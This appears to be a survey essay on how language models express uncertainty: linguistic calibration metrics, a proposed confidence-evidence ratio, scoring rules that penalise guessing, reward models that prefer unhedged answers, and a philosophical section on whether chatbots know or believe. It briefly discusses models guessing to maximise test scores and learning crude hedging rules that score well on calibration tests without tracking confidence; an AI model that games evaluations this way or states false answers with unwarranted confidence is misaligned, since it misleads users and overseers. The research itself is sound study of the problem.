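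The example doesn't support DeVilling's conclusion that the solution isn't better calibration metrics, because we can treat the wording as another confidence signal and measure its calibration too. If readers take "The answer is X" to mean 100%, the wording has a calibration error of 0.3 on these 50 answers. The hidden number has an error of 0, so the model is perfectly calibrated only for a number that its users never see. Researchers use the term *linguistic calibration* for agreement between the certainty that an answer's wording conveys and the chance that the answer is right. Mielke and colleagues were using linguistic calibration to reduce models' overconfidence as early as 2022.

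DeVilling proposes that a model vary its wording with its confidence. Above 90% confidence, the model would answer without hedging. Between 60% and 80%, it would add something like "though I'm not certain", and below 60% it would put the uncertainty first. DeVilling doesn't suggest any wording for 80% to 90%. The model would get as many answers right as before, but users could tell which answers to check.

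### Three standards for one sentence

DeVilling argues that an output should be worded as strongly as the evidence for it warrants, but the proposed remedy matches the wording to the model's confidence. Confidence can differ from the evidence, and both can differ from how often such answers are right.

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot when a parcel will arrive, and the chatbot has no tracking record. It says "Thursday" in nine out of ten replies to the same question, so its confidence signal, measured by agreement among its replies, is 90%. Such answers are right 70% of the time because this retailer's vans happen to reach most customers on Thursdays. But the chatbot's input contains nothing about the vans, and general facts about parcels support only a range of days.

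| The wording should match | In this case | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| How often such answers are right | 70% | "It will probably arrive on Thursday." |
| The model's own confidence signal | 90% | "It will almost certainly arrive on Thursday." |
| The evidence available | No record | "Packages like this usually take three to five days, but I have no tracking data." |

"Probably" would likely be the most useful wording for a customer deciding whether to stay at home, since it indicates how often such dates turn out right. But it doesn't show that the chatbot had no particular reason to name Thursday, and it would become misleading as soon as the retailer changed its van routes. If the retailer put the van timetable in the chatbot's input, the evidence would support "probably Thursday" too, and the first and third standards would agree.

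Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, defend the second standard, which they call *faithful uncertainty*. Here, "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. They argue that this is easier to achieve than matching the wording to the truth, because a model's confidence signal is already available inside it, while the information about the world needed to match the truth may not be. They accept that a faithful model will still make some errors in confident language, which they call "honest mistakes".

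This is a reasonable target for engineers, but it isn't enough for the customer. In the example, she would read "almost certainly" beside dates that are wrong 30% of the time, and she doesn't care whether the chatbot would give the same answer again. Faithful wording helps her only if the signal behind it is also calibrated.

### Turning "probably" into a number

To test any of these standards, researchers need to measure how much certainty a text conveys. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), an earlier paper by Yona and others, divides a response into separate claims and considers the *decisiveness* of each. In its example, a response states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician, then gives 1961 as his birth year but adds "I think" and "I'm not sure". The claim about his birth year is much less decisive than the first.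 The response is faithful if the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's confidence in it.

A simple score for a response is 1 minus the average gap across its claims. Suppose the wording of the second claim conveys 40%, but nine out of ten repeated answers give 1961. The gap is 0.5. If the first claim has no gap, the average is 0.25 and the response scores 0.75. Obama was born in 1961, but the score doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

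The difficult part is deciding what probability the wording conveys, such as 40%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) relies on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead uses language models. One lists hedging expressions, and three smaller ones, told to ignore the factual content, score sentences containing those expressions from 0 to 100. The method then fits a probability distribution to the scores for each expression, so "probably" gets a spread of values instead of a single one.

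Assigning each hedge a range of probabilities seems right, because people disagree about what hedges mean. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses the average of human ratings, but acknowledges that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% to one reader and 70% to another. Wording calibrated to the average rating could therefore mislead both readers.

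We can avoid assigning percentages by asking only whether hedges tend to go with wrong answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) measures the calibration of wording with Yule's *Y*, a statistic from 1912 for how strongly two yes-or-no properties go together. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of unhedged answers that are right and wrong, and *c* and *d* the numbers of hedged answers that are right and wrong. Then:

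$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

*Y* is 1 if every hedged answer is wrong and every unhedged one is right, and 0 if hedges have no connection with errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 flat answers, of which 64 are right, and 20 hedged answers, of which 4 are right. *Y* is then (32 − 8) / (32 + 8), or 0.6. The hedges are informative, but *Y* doesn't tell us whether "probably" was the right hedge for answers that are correct only 20% of the time. (It wasn't.)

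Most models do badly by default, whichever method researchers use. The 2024 paper on faithfulness found that leading models typically sounded sure of their answers even when their confidence was low. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated unless the prompt asked for hedging or further training had taught it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, however good the explanations were. It also reviews one in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when a user might most need those explanations.

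Training can improve the wording, but Yona and colleagues point out a difficulty with training a model on sample answers that say "I don't know" to certain questions. The samples stay the same while training changes what the model can answer, so the model may learn to hedge about facts it gets right every time. It may also learn a crude rule, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure person. A model that followed this rule could do quite well on a test of linguistic calibration, because answers about obscure people are often wrong, but its wording wouldn't depend on its confidence in the particular answer. This hardly matters on the first standard, but it is a failure on the second.

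### What readers take from the wording

Even well-chosen hedges don't help readers who ignore them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people in the United States, who each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The participants never saw the models' confidence signals, which came from token probabilities.

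In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, a measure of this ability on which guessing scores 0.5, was about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own signals scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations did not convey most of it to readers.

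For the second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", each at three lengths. Participants' confidence rose with both the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation. The long explanations ran to roughly 60 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest contained only the answer and the hedge. The extra length did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

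Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's signal, so that "I am not sure" went with low confidence and "I am sure" with high confidence. In those ratings, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This simulates a chatbot with well-matched wording, but nobody in the study used such a chatbot throughout, so we don't know how people would treat its hedges once they had learned to rely on them. The models are also several years old, though this probably matters less for the result about readers, since the hedges were simple English phrases.

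The matched wording did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. A hedge can give readers a reason to look elsewhere, but that helps little if they have no other source, and these participants knew little about the subjects. They gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

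*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that the benefit of hedging depended on which answers were hedged. When the researchers hedged exactly the turns where the AI system was wrong, people accepted 34% of those turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. Real systems can't place hedges this precisely, because a system that could identify all its errors would correct them. When the hedges instead followed the system's own uncertainty, they fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance of the wrong turns fell by about 16 percentage points, but this could have been chance, and acceptance of correct turns seemed to fall by about as much. With so few turns, the study can't rule out a real benefit from such hedges, but it shows that results with perfectly placed hedges are a poor guide to what an actual system will achieve.

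### A ratio of confidence to evidence

These studies compare wording with correctness or with a confidence signal. DeVilling wants to compare it with evidence, and proposes the Confidence-Evidence Ratio:

$$\Phi = \frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}$$

The *E* stands for expected, or average, value. Confidence here means how forcefully a claim is asserted, which DeVilling would measure by looking for hedges and qualifiers. A ratio near 1 is meant to show that this force is in proportion to the evidence. A much higher ratio indicates overstatement, and a much lower one indicates needless hedging.

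If we average over many outputs, mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose we score force and support from 0 to 1. Half of a chatbot's outputs are flat statements with middling support, so they score 1 for force and 0.5 for support. The other half are hedged statements with excellent support, so they score 0.5 for force and 1 for support. Both averages are 0.75, so their ratio is 1, even though every output is worded either too strongly or too weakly.

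Averaging the ratios for each output doesn't solve the problem. Half the ratios would be 2 and half would be 0.5, so the average would be 1.25, which looks like mild overstatement. It would be better to average the size of the gap between force and support, as calibration error does with confidence and accuracy. The average gap here is 0.5, which correctly suggests a serious mismatch.

DeVilling describes the numerator as the expected force of "the output", so perhaps the ratio is meant for one output at a time. That avoids the cancelling, but if the chatbot in DeVilling's first example has no evidence for "Thursday", its support is 0, and we can't divide by 0. The ratio also treats unequal errors alike. A force of 0.02 with support of 0.01 gives a ratio of 2, and so does a force of 1 with support of 0.5, but only the second would mislead anyone.

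Measuring support is harder than choosing a formula. DeVilling suggests measuring how much an output overlaps with documents that a search retrieves, or how close it is to the model's training data. A popular myth would score well on the second measure, since many people have written it down. DeVilling warns in a footnote that a model's fit to its training text isn't justification, that overlap depends on the quality of the documents, and that counting citations may reward long-windedness. DeVilling offers the ratio only as a guide and leaves the measurement of support as an open problem.

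The ratio is a clear enough statement of the aim. The retailer could also apply the idea without the ratio, at least for deliveries, by checking whether the software retrieved a tracking record and whether the answer's wording reflects whether it did. This would be much harder for questions about history, where the evidence isn't in one place.

### Withholding a claim

Hedging weakens the claim an output makes, and abstaining avoids making one. A chatbot that replies "I don't know when your package will arrive" has given no delivery date to check for support. Although the reply mentions knowledge, the customer can take it to mean only that the chatbot is not offering a date. Abstaining can still be a mistake. If the chatbot's input included the tracking record, for example, it should have given the date.

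Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, persist partly because of how developers test models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

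They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above 0 exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so it pays to answer only when confidence exceeds the threshold. We can apply the rule to DeVilling's 50 trivia answers, of which 35 were right and 15 wrong:

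| Threshold | Cost of an error | Score for answering all 50 | Score for abstaining on all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −10 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −100 | 0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

Some exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because otherwise no single model can be best, since harsher penalties favour models that abstain more. With a stated threshold, one model can do well at every level by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below that threshold. They call this *behavioural calibration*, and evaluators can check it from right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, without asking the model for a percentage.

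One proposal is to change the main tests instead of adding special tests for hallucination, because a model that abstains will still score worse on all the others. Training that rewards only right answers also discourages abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes having the model also state its confidence as a percentage, and adding a Brier score for that percentage to the reward.

### Why models have something to invent

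The argument about tests explains why models guess, but not why so many of their guesses are false. In an earlier paper on pretraining, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model which predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. "Calibrated" has a different sense here, roughly that the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text match how common such text is.

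Their result concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. As Kalai and colleagues restate it, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it is a standard way to estimate how many facts don't appear at all. A model that has learned how people write about birthdays will also write about the missing ones, and has no way to get them right.

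Kalai and colleagues extend this by comparing a model's errors when it writes with its errors when it sorts true statements from false ones. Suppose we use the model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of true statements and plausible errors. When the model writes, its rate of false statements will be at least about twice its error rate at sorting. It can't do much better than chance at sorting birthdays it has never seen, so it will get most of them wrong when it writes.

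The proofs apply to models that fit their training text well, and developers can change that behaviour in post-training, so hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be a terrible model of human writing. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that models can abstain when uncertain.

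*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes hallucination to both a lack of knowledge and a bad incentive, but it doesn't separate the two experimentally, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. So we don't know how much hallucination would disappear if every test changed its scoring. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

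If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones very well, abstaining to avoid errors means withholding many right answers too. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence signal had an AUROC of 0.71, towards the lower end of the 0.70 to 0.85 they found in published results. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it had to withhold about 28%.

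For this reason, they prefer hedging to abstaining. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a hundred answers, abstaining on all of them prevents about 40 errors but loses about 60 right answers. Hedging keeps the right answers while warning readers that each one may be wrong. They would also redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a suitably hedged error would no longer count. This change makes no answer more accurate, and a developer could report fewer hallucinations just by adding "I think" to every answer. The new definition is defensible only if the hedges vary with the model's confidence and readers take them into account. Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues suggest that readers do take them into account.

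### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put the threshold rule into the prompts of small open models. The main test gave 1,000 short factual questions to 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used an equivalent scoring system in which abstaining earns *t*, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With a threshold of 75%, every model scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

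Moon then added one line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%, but the models were responding to the phrase "I abstain" and not to the threshold. With the same line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction.

Without the extra line, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly *less* often. Some models also declined to answer a question at one threshold but answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if the chance of being right hasn't changed. In the worst case, a model did this on 40% of the questions.

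At least part of the failure was in applying the rule, because the models still failed when they didn't have to estimate their chance of being right. Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.04. The scale is demanding, since a model that responded to the threshold gradually could score about 0.2, but 0.04 is still very low.

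Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues have since found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would still have scored higher by always abstaining. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence signal was lower, even with no threshold in the prompt. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Moon also cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructions set the threshold at only 10%. So GPT-4o seems to have its own level of caution, which instructions change only partly.

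A retailer could instead use ordinary software to compare a confidence signal with the threshold and replace the chatbot's answer with "I don't know" if the signal was too low. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers. Moon tried this with P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, after adjusting it on questions with known answers. At a threshold of 50%, this method clearly beat the "I abstain" line. But when Moon adjusted the signal on one set of questions and used it on another, it did worse than that line at a threshold of 75%. Other calibrated signals also haven't transferred well to new questions.

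### Do people prefer confident answers?

DeVilling blames flat wording on post-training, arguing that the people who rate answers consistently prefer fluent, assertive ones to hedged ones, and that developers train models to please them. DeVilling cites a 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues for this claim, but that paper is about summarising text, so it is at best indirect evidence about how people rate answers to questions.

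*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested the idea on collections of human ratings. Phrases of strong certainty were slightly more common in the answers that raters rejected, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Raters were also biased against hedges. DeVilling is right that hedging is unpopular, but raters don't seem to want emphatic claims of certainty either. They prefer a plain statement such as "It will arrive on Thursday", which conveys nearly as much certainty.

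Developers use these ratings to train *reward models*, which predict how people would rate an answer, and then use the predictions to train the chatbot. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added certainty 0.82. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared wrong answers with and without hedges, and every reward model it tested scored the unhedged versions higher. This comparison is better evidence of a bias than human ratings of different answers, because hedged answers in ordinary data might also be worse in other ways.

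*One Bias After Another* proposes that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. This ranking produces sensible behaviour on average, though it might seem unfair to a model that hedges a lucky guess and gets a lower reward than if it had sounded sure. If the four rewards are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, hedging lowers the reward by 0.2 when the answer is right and raises it by 0.6 when it is wrong, so hedging gives a higher average reward whenever the chance of being right is below 75%. This works like the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues, with a hedge in place of "I don't know".

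If a reward model scores hedged answers below plain ones whether they are right or wrong, there is no incentive to hedge, even when the answer is doubtful. *One Bias After Another* reports a correction that reduces this bias in all the models tested and makes the preference for hedging depend partly on how uncertain the reward model is.

Raters may have had a good reason to dislike hedges, because a chatbot that says "I could be wrong" after every answer gives its users nothing to act on. Yona and colleagues suggest hedging only the part of an answer that is in doubt, such as a date or a line of code. If the retailer's records show that the package left the warehouse on Monday, the delivery chatbot could say so without hedging, then add that the package will probably arrive on Thursday.

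## Can a system know something without believing it?

Suppose a delivery chatbot reads the carrier's record and tells a customer that her package will arrive on Thursday, and the package arrives that day. If a clerk had done this, we would say he knew when it would arrive. On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. The chatbot's claim is true and has the same support as the clerk's, so the main obstacle to saying the chatbot knew is that it may not have believed what it said.

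People have responded to this in four ways. Some say the output works as a knowledge claim but the system knows nothing. Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires belief. Others accept that it does, but think belief requires so little that some AI systems have it. Chalmers uses a substitute for belief and leaves open whether it is actual belief.

### Claims without a knower

DeVilling says that language models lack beliefs and have only "knowledge-like functional states". The models' text follows patterns in the training data, and users treat it as informative. DeVilling thinks this is all that functional evaluation needs.

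Shanahan compares a language model to an encyclopedia. Wikipedia contains the knowledge that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but saying that Wikipedia *knows* this is a figure of speech. He thinks the same of a model considered apart from the software around it. Perhaps the model knows that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. A model can also know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", which doesn't involve any fact about the world.

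This shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but not that a model can have one without the other. A network that had learned where countries are would be better at predicting text about them. Shanahan also says a model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether its sentences are true. That is hard to reconcile with the internal patterns Williams and Bayne describe, which track whether a statement is true.

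Shanahan's more persuasive argument is that nothing can have beliefs about the world unless it can update them in light of evidence. A model by itself can't consult outside sources, such as a map. He thinks the word "belief" is "a little less misleading" for a chatbot that can, although he still finds it very different from a person. The chatbot that reads the carrier's record can consult an outside source, so his argument gives us less reason to deny that it has beliefs.

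Quattrociocchi and colleagues also worry about readers, who get fluent answers without doing the work of judgement and so feel that they understand more than they do. They call this "epistemia". They say that generative systems have no internal place for testing, withdrawing or defending a claim. Chatbots do defend and withdraw claims when users challenge them, so the objection must be that these replies don't come from the right kind of internal process. The other side disputes this.

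If the system knows nothing and no employee looked at the record, perhaps nobody knew that the package was coming on Thursday until the customer read the message. This is no stranger than saying that nobody knows the temperature of an empty room with a thermometer on the wall.

### The examinee who thought she was guessing

In 1966, Colin Radford argued that people can know things they don't believe. His example was Jean, who is sure he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth died, he feels he is guessing, but many of his answers are right. Radford thought Jean knew that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it. Most philosophers disagreed, and David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge.

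In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) surveyed passers-by on a university campus in Wisconsin. They wrote five stories, including a version of Radford's in which a student called Kate has memorised the date for an exam. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate's mind goes blank, and she writes "1603" as a guess. Each participant read one story and said either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

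| Story | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kate panics and guesses the date she had memorised | 87% | 37% |
| Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet has good evidence that athletes do as well as her other students, but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has just seen a film about aliens in taps, and shouts when a friend turns on the tap | 83% | 30% |
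| Tim dismisses overwhelming evidence that his wife is having an affair | 87% | 67% |
| All five | 77% | 41% |

The difference was statistically significant for Kate, Juliet and Jamie. This may be because people avoid "believes" when they could say "knows", just as we avoid saying someone ate some of the cake when she ate all of it. But in another version Kate wrote "1613", which she couldn't have known, and still only 27% said she believed it.

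However, 77% of respondents said that Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that people took "thought" to mean something like "guessed". They may be right, but "think" is the ordinary word for what philosophers call believing, so the result makes Kate a less convincing example of knowledge without belief.

They explain the five cases with an idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Knowing something is a capacity to get it right, while believing it is a tendency to think and act accordingly. Ben can recall that the bridge is closed, but he tends to forget it when he is enjoying his music.

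Language models often seem to have a capacity without the matching tendency. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked GPT-5.2 about a faulty step in its own proof, it correctly rejected the step, but it had not applied this standard while writing the proof. On Ryle's distinction, we might say it knew the step was invalid but didn't quite believe it. A chatbot that can read the carrier's record has the capacity to get the delivery date right, while one without access to the record doesn't, even if it happens to name the right day.

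The stories give weaker support to the claim that a system with no beliefs at all can know something. Kate, Ben and the others have many beliefs. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel describe these characters as partway between believing and not believing the thing in question, and suggest that nobody can have the capacity without at least a little of the tendency.

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that Kate believes the date after all. You know that 7 + 5 = 12 even when you are asleep, so the belief that knowledge requires must be *dispositional*, meaning that the information is available to your mind even when you aren't thinking of it. Kate has the date in her memory and presumably uses it when she "guesses". Her panic masks the belief without removing it, much as careful packing keeps a glass from breaking but leaves it fragile.

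Rose and Schaffer first confirmed that Kate's case divides people as reported. Of the 35 people who answered both questions about her, 18 said she knew the date but didn't believe it, and 10 said she both knew and believed it. But when Rose and Schaffer worded the questions to bring out the dispositional sense of belief, people's answers fitted the traditional view that knowledge requires belief. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and argues that we still shouldn't treat the traditional view as the default.

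These surveys show how people use the words "know" and "believe", and usage may vary between languages and cultures. They can't settle what knowledge is, but they make it harder to dismiss the idea of knowledge without belief as confused.

### Asking less of belief

Rose and Schaffer defend the traditional view that knowledge requires belief by using a weaker definition of belief. If belief requires only that information be available, a machine may be able to meet that requirement too, although they were writing about information available to a mind.

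Several theories of belief are undemanding. On Jerry Fodor's theory, a system believes *p* if it has an internal state that has *p* as its content and plays the causal role we expect of a belief. According to Daniel Dennett, we are justified in attributing beliefs to something when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Neither theory requires consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories allow for beliefs in language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act. A theory that defines belief by the details of human psychology would be harder for a machine to satisfy.

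Most people in the debate argue about one mental capacity at a time. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have written a book manuscript, *Going Whole Hog*, that Grzankowski and colleagues describe as a broad defence of inflationism. But Cappelen and Dever take no position on whether AI systems are conscious.

Grzankowski and colleagues defend *modest inflationism*. People readily say that chatbots know and believe things, and Grzankowski and colleagues treat this as evidence about what "know" and "believe" mean, though science could overturn it. They compare these words to "plant". Biologists discovered that kelp isn't a plant, but everyday use of the word still helped them work out which group of organisms it applies to. Grzankowski and colleagues are much more cautious about attributing consciousness to chatbots, because it seems to require far more than belief or knowledge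 does.

An undemanding theory such as Fodor's may be false, in which case a chatbot could satisfy it without believing anything. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a state meeting Fodor's conditions would still be a genuine mental state of a leaner kind, which they call "F-belief", even if human belief involves more. A sceptic will ask why F-belief counts as mental and not just as similar to something mental. And if human belief does involve more, F-belief may give the chatbot only a leaner kind of knowledge.

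Goldstein and Levinstein reach a more tentative conclusion in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They ask whether models' outputs are stable enough that the pursuit of goals best explains them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers starts from interpretivism, the theory that a system believes *p* if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*. Because this theory is controversial, he uses its definition for *quasi-belief* instead. A chatbot that consistently treats Thursday as a package's delivery date quasi-believes that the package will arrive on Thursday. If that quasi-belief is also true and well supported, we could replace belief with quasi-belief in the traditional account of knowledge and say that the chatbot quasi-knows the date.

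*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes passages in which Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon thinks this makes the term too weak, because it does not distinguish a modern language model from ELIZA and only postpones the question of whether the model has real beliefs.

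The objection that this description also fits a vacuum cleaner is fair if we want to know what kind of thing a language model is. It matters less if we only want to say that the chatbot consistently gives the same date, because the description can be accurate about both.

Congdon also objects that a single prompt can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, for example by telling it to play a villain. But a quasi-belief describes behaviour, so we can limit the description to the conditions in which it holds. The delivery date the chatbot gives should change when the carrier's record changes. If the date also changes when the customer asks for the answer in the style of a pirate, the quasi-belief was not robust.

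### Why leave belief out?

The four positions disagree about the chatbot that read the record, but agree about one that had no record and guessed the right day.

| Position | Read the record and was right | Had no record and was right by luck |
|---|---|---|
| Only the output counts as a knowledge claim | A well-supported claim, but no knowledge | An unsupported claim and no knowledge |
| Knowledge doesn't require belief | Probably knows | Doesn't know |
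| Belief requires little | Probably believes and knows | May believe, but doesn't know |
| Quasi-belief | Quasi-believes; whether it knows is open | May quasi-believe, but doesn't know |

The customer can therefore reject an unsupported date without choosing between them. She needs to decide by Wednesday whether to stay at home, so she can't wait for philosophers to settle their argument about Radford's examinee, which has gone on since 1966.

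*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges that there is no universally accepted theory of belief. It represents an AI system's beliefs as a causal model and uses "belief" in this precise sense, without claiming that the system has a mind or is conscious.

Choosing a more neutral word doesn't always help. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue, a speaker replaces "beliefs" with "probability distribution", and someone objects that the numbers may not behave like probabilities. The speaker tries "belief-like representation", and the audience asks what that means. The speaker then tries "risk representations" and meets the objection that models don't feel things. Functional evaluation avoids some of this trouble by changing the question to whether the claim has support.

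Functional evaluation also uses public tests. The retailer, the customer and a court can all check the carrier's record to see when the package came. Tests for belief can be public too, such as checking whether a chatbot gives the same date twice, but people who agree on the results may still disagree about whether they show belief. People may also disagree about functional evaluation, such as which success rate to use, but those disputes don't depend on a theory of mind.

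Shanahan's further reason is that mental vocabulary can mislead people about when to trust a system. They may expect it to match a person at tasks where it can't, or fail to notice where it does better. A customer who hears that the chatbot "knows" when her package is coming may assume it would also have noticed a postal strike, as a clerk probably would.

Shanahan doesn't want to ban words like "thinks". "My phone thinks we are in the car park" is harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to reason with the phone. The shorthand is easier to take literally with a language model, since telling the model to "think step by step" can improve its answers. Shanahan's warning is sensible, but he supports it with argument, not experiments, so we don't know how much misplaced trust comes from this vocabulary. Avoiding it entirely would also be difficult, since even "confidence signal" borrows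 a word for a state of mind.

### Brittle performance and causal history

Some people think we should go further and deny that language models have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues examine two ways of arguing for this. One, which they call the *robustness strategy*, starts from the models' failures:

1. If a model has some mental capacity, it should do well at the whole range of tasks for which that capacity is enough.
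2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

We reason this way about people. If a student does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we wonder whether he memorised the answers.

But a failure may have another explanation. Language models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", apparently because they receive the word as a few tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. Grzankowski and colleagues think this is more like a problem with perception than with thinking.

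People also make odd mistakes. After studying a list such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", they often confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it should have been Noah. Some language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The models gave this answer even when the story was changed so that the mother died instead.

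It can also be hard to say which failures matter. People usually feel uncomfortable when they see evidence against their beliefs. If we define belief to include this discomfort, a machine that lacks it has no beliefs, but under a generous theory like Dennett's, even a chess computer may have some.

These are good reasons not to conclude much from an isolated failure. But if we used them to excuse every failure, no result could count against a model's having beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues avoid this by accepting that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks a mental capacity.

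The other argument, the *etiological strategy*, appeals to how a model came to produce its output. According to one version, the chatbot answered "Thursday" because its calculations made "Thursday" a likely next token, so we don't need belief to explain the answer.

This argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both conditions. We can explain why a clerk said "Thursday" by describing his neurons, but most people don't conclude that his beliefs had nothing to do with it. Training a model to predict text doesn't obviously rule out mental capacities either, since predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is also an arithmetic task.

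The explanation that a model "predicts the next token" is simpler, but it fits any output the model could produce, so it doesn't help us predict which one it will produce. The explanation that a model can work out what other people believe at least predicts that it will succeed at other tasks requiring that ability. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the argument works better for consciousness. Models learn from many human descriptions of feelings, which may fully explain why they produce such descriptions themselves.

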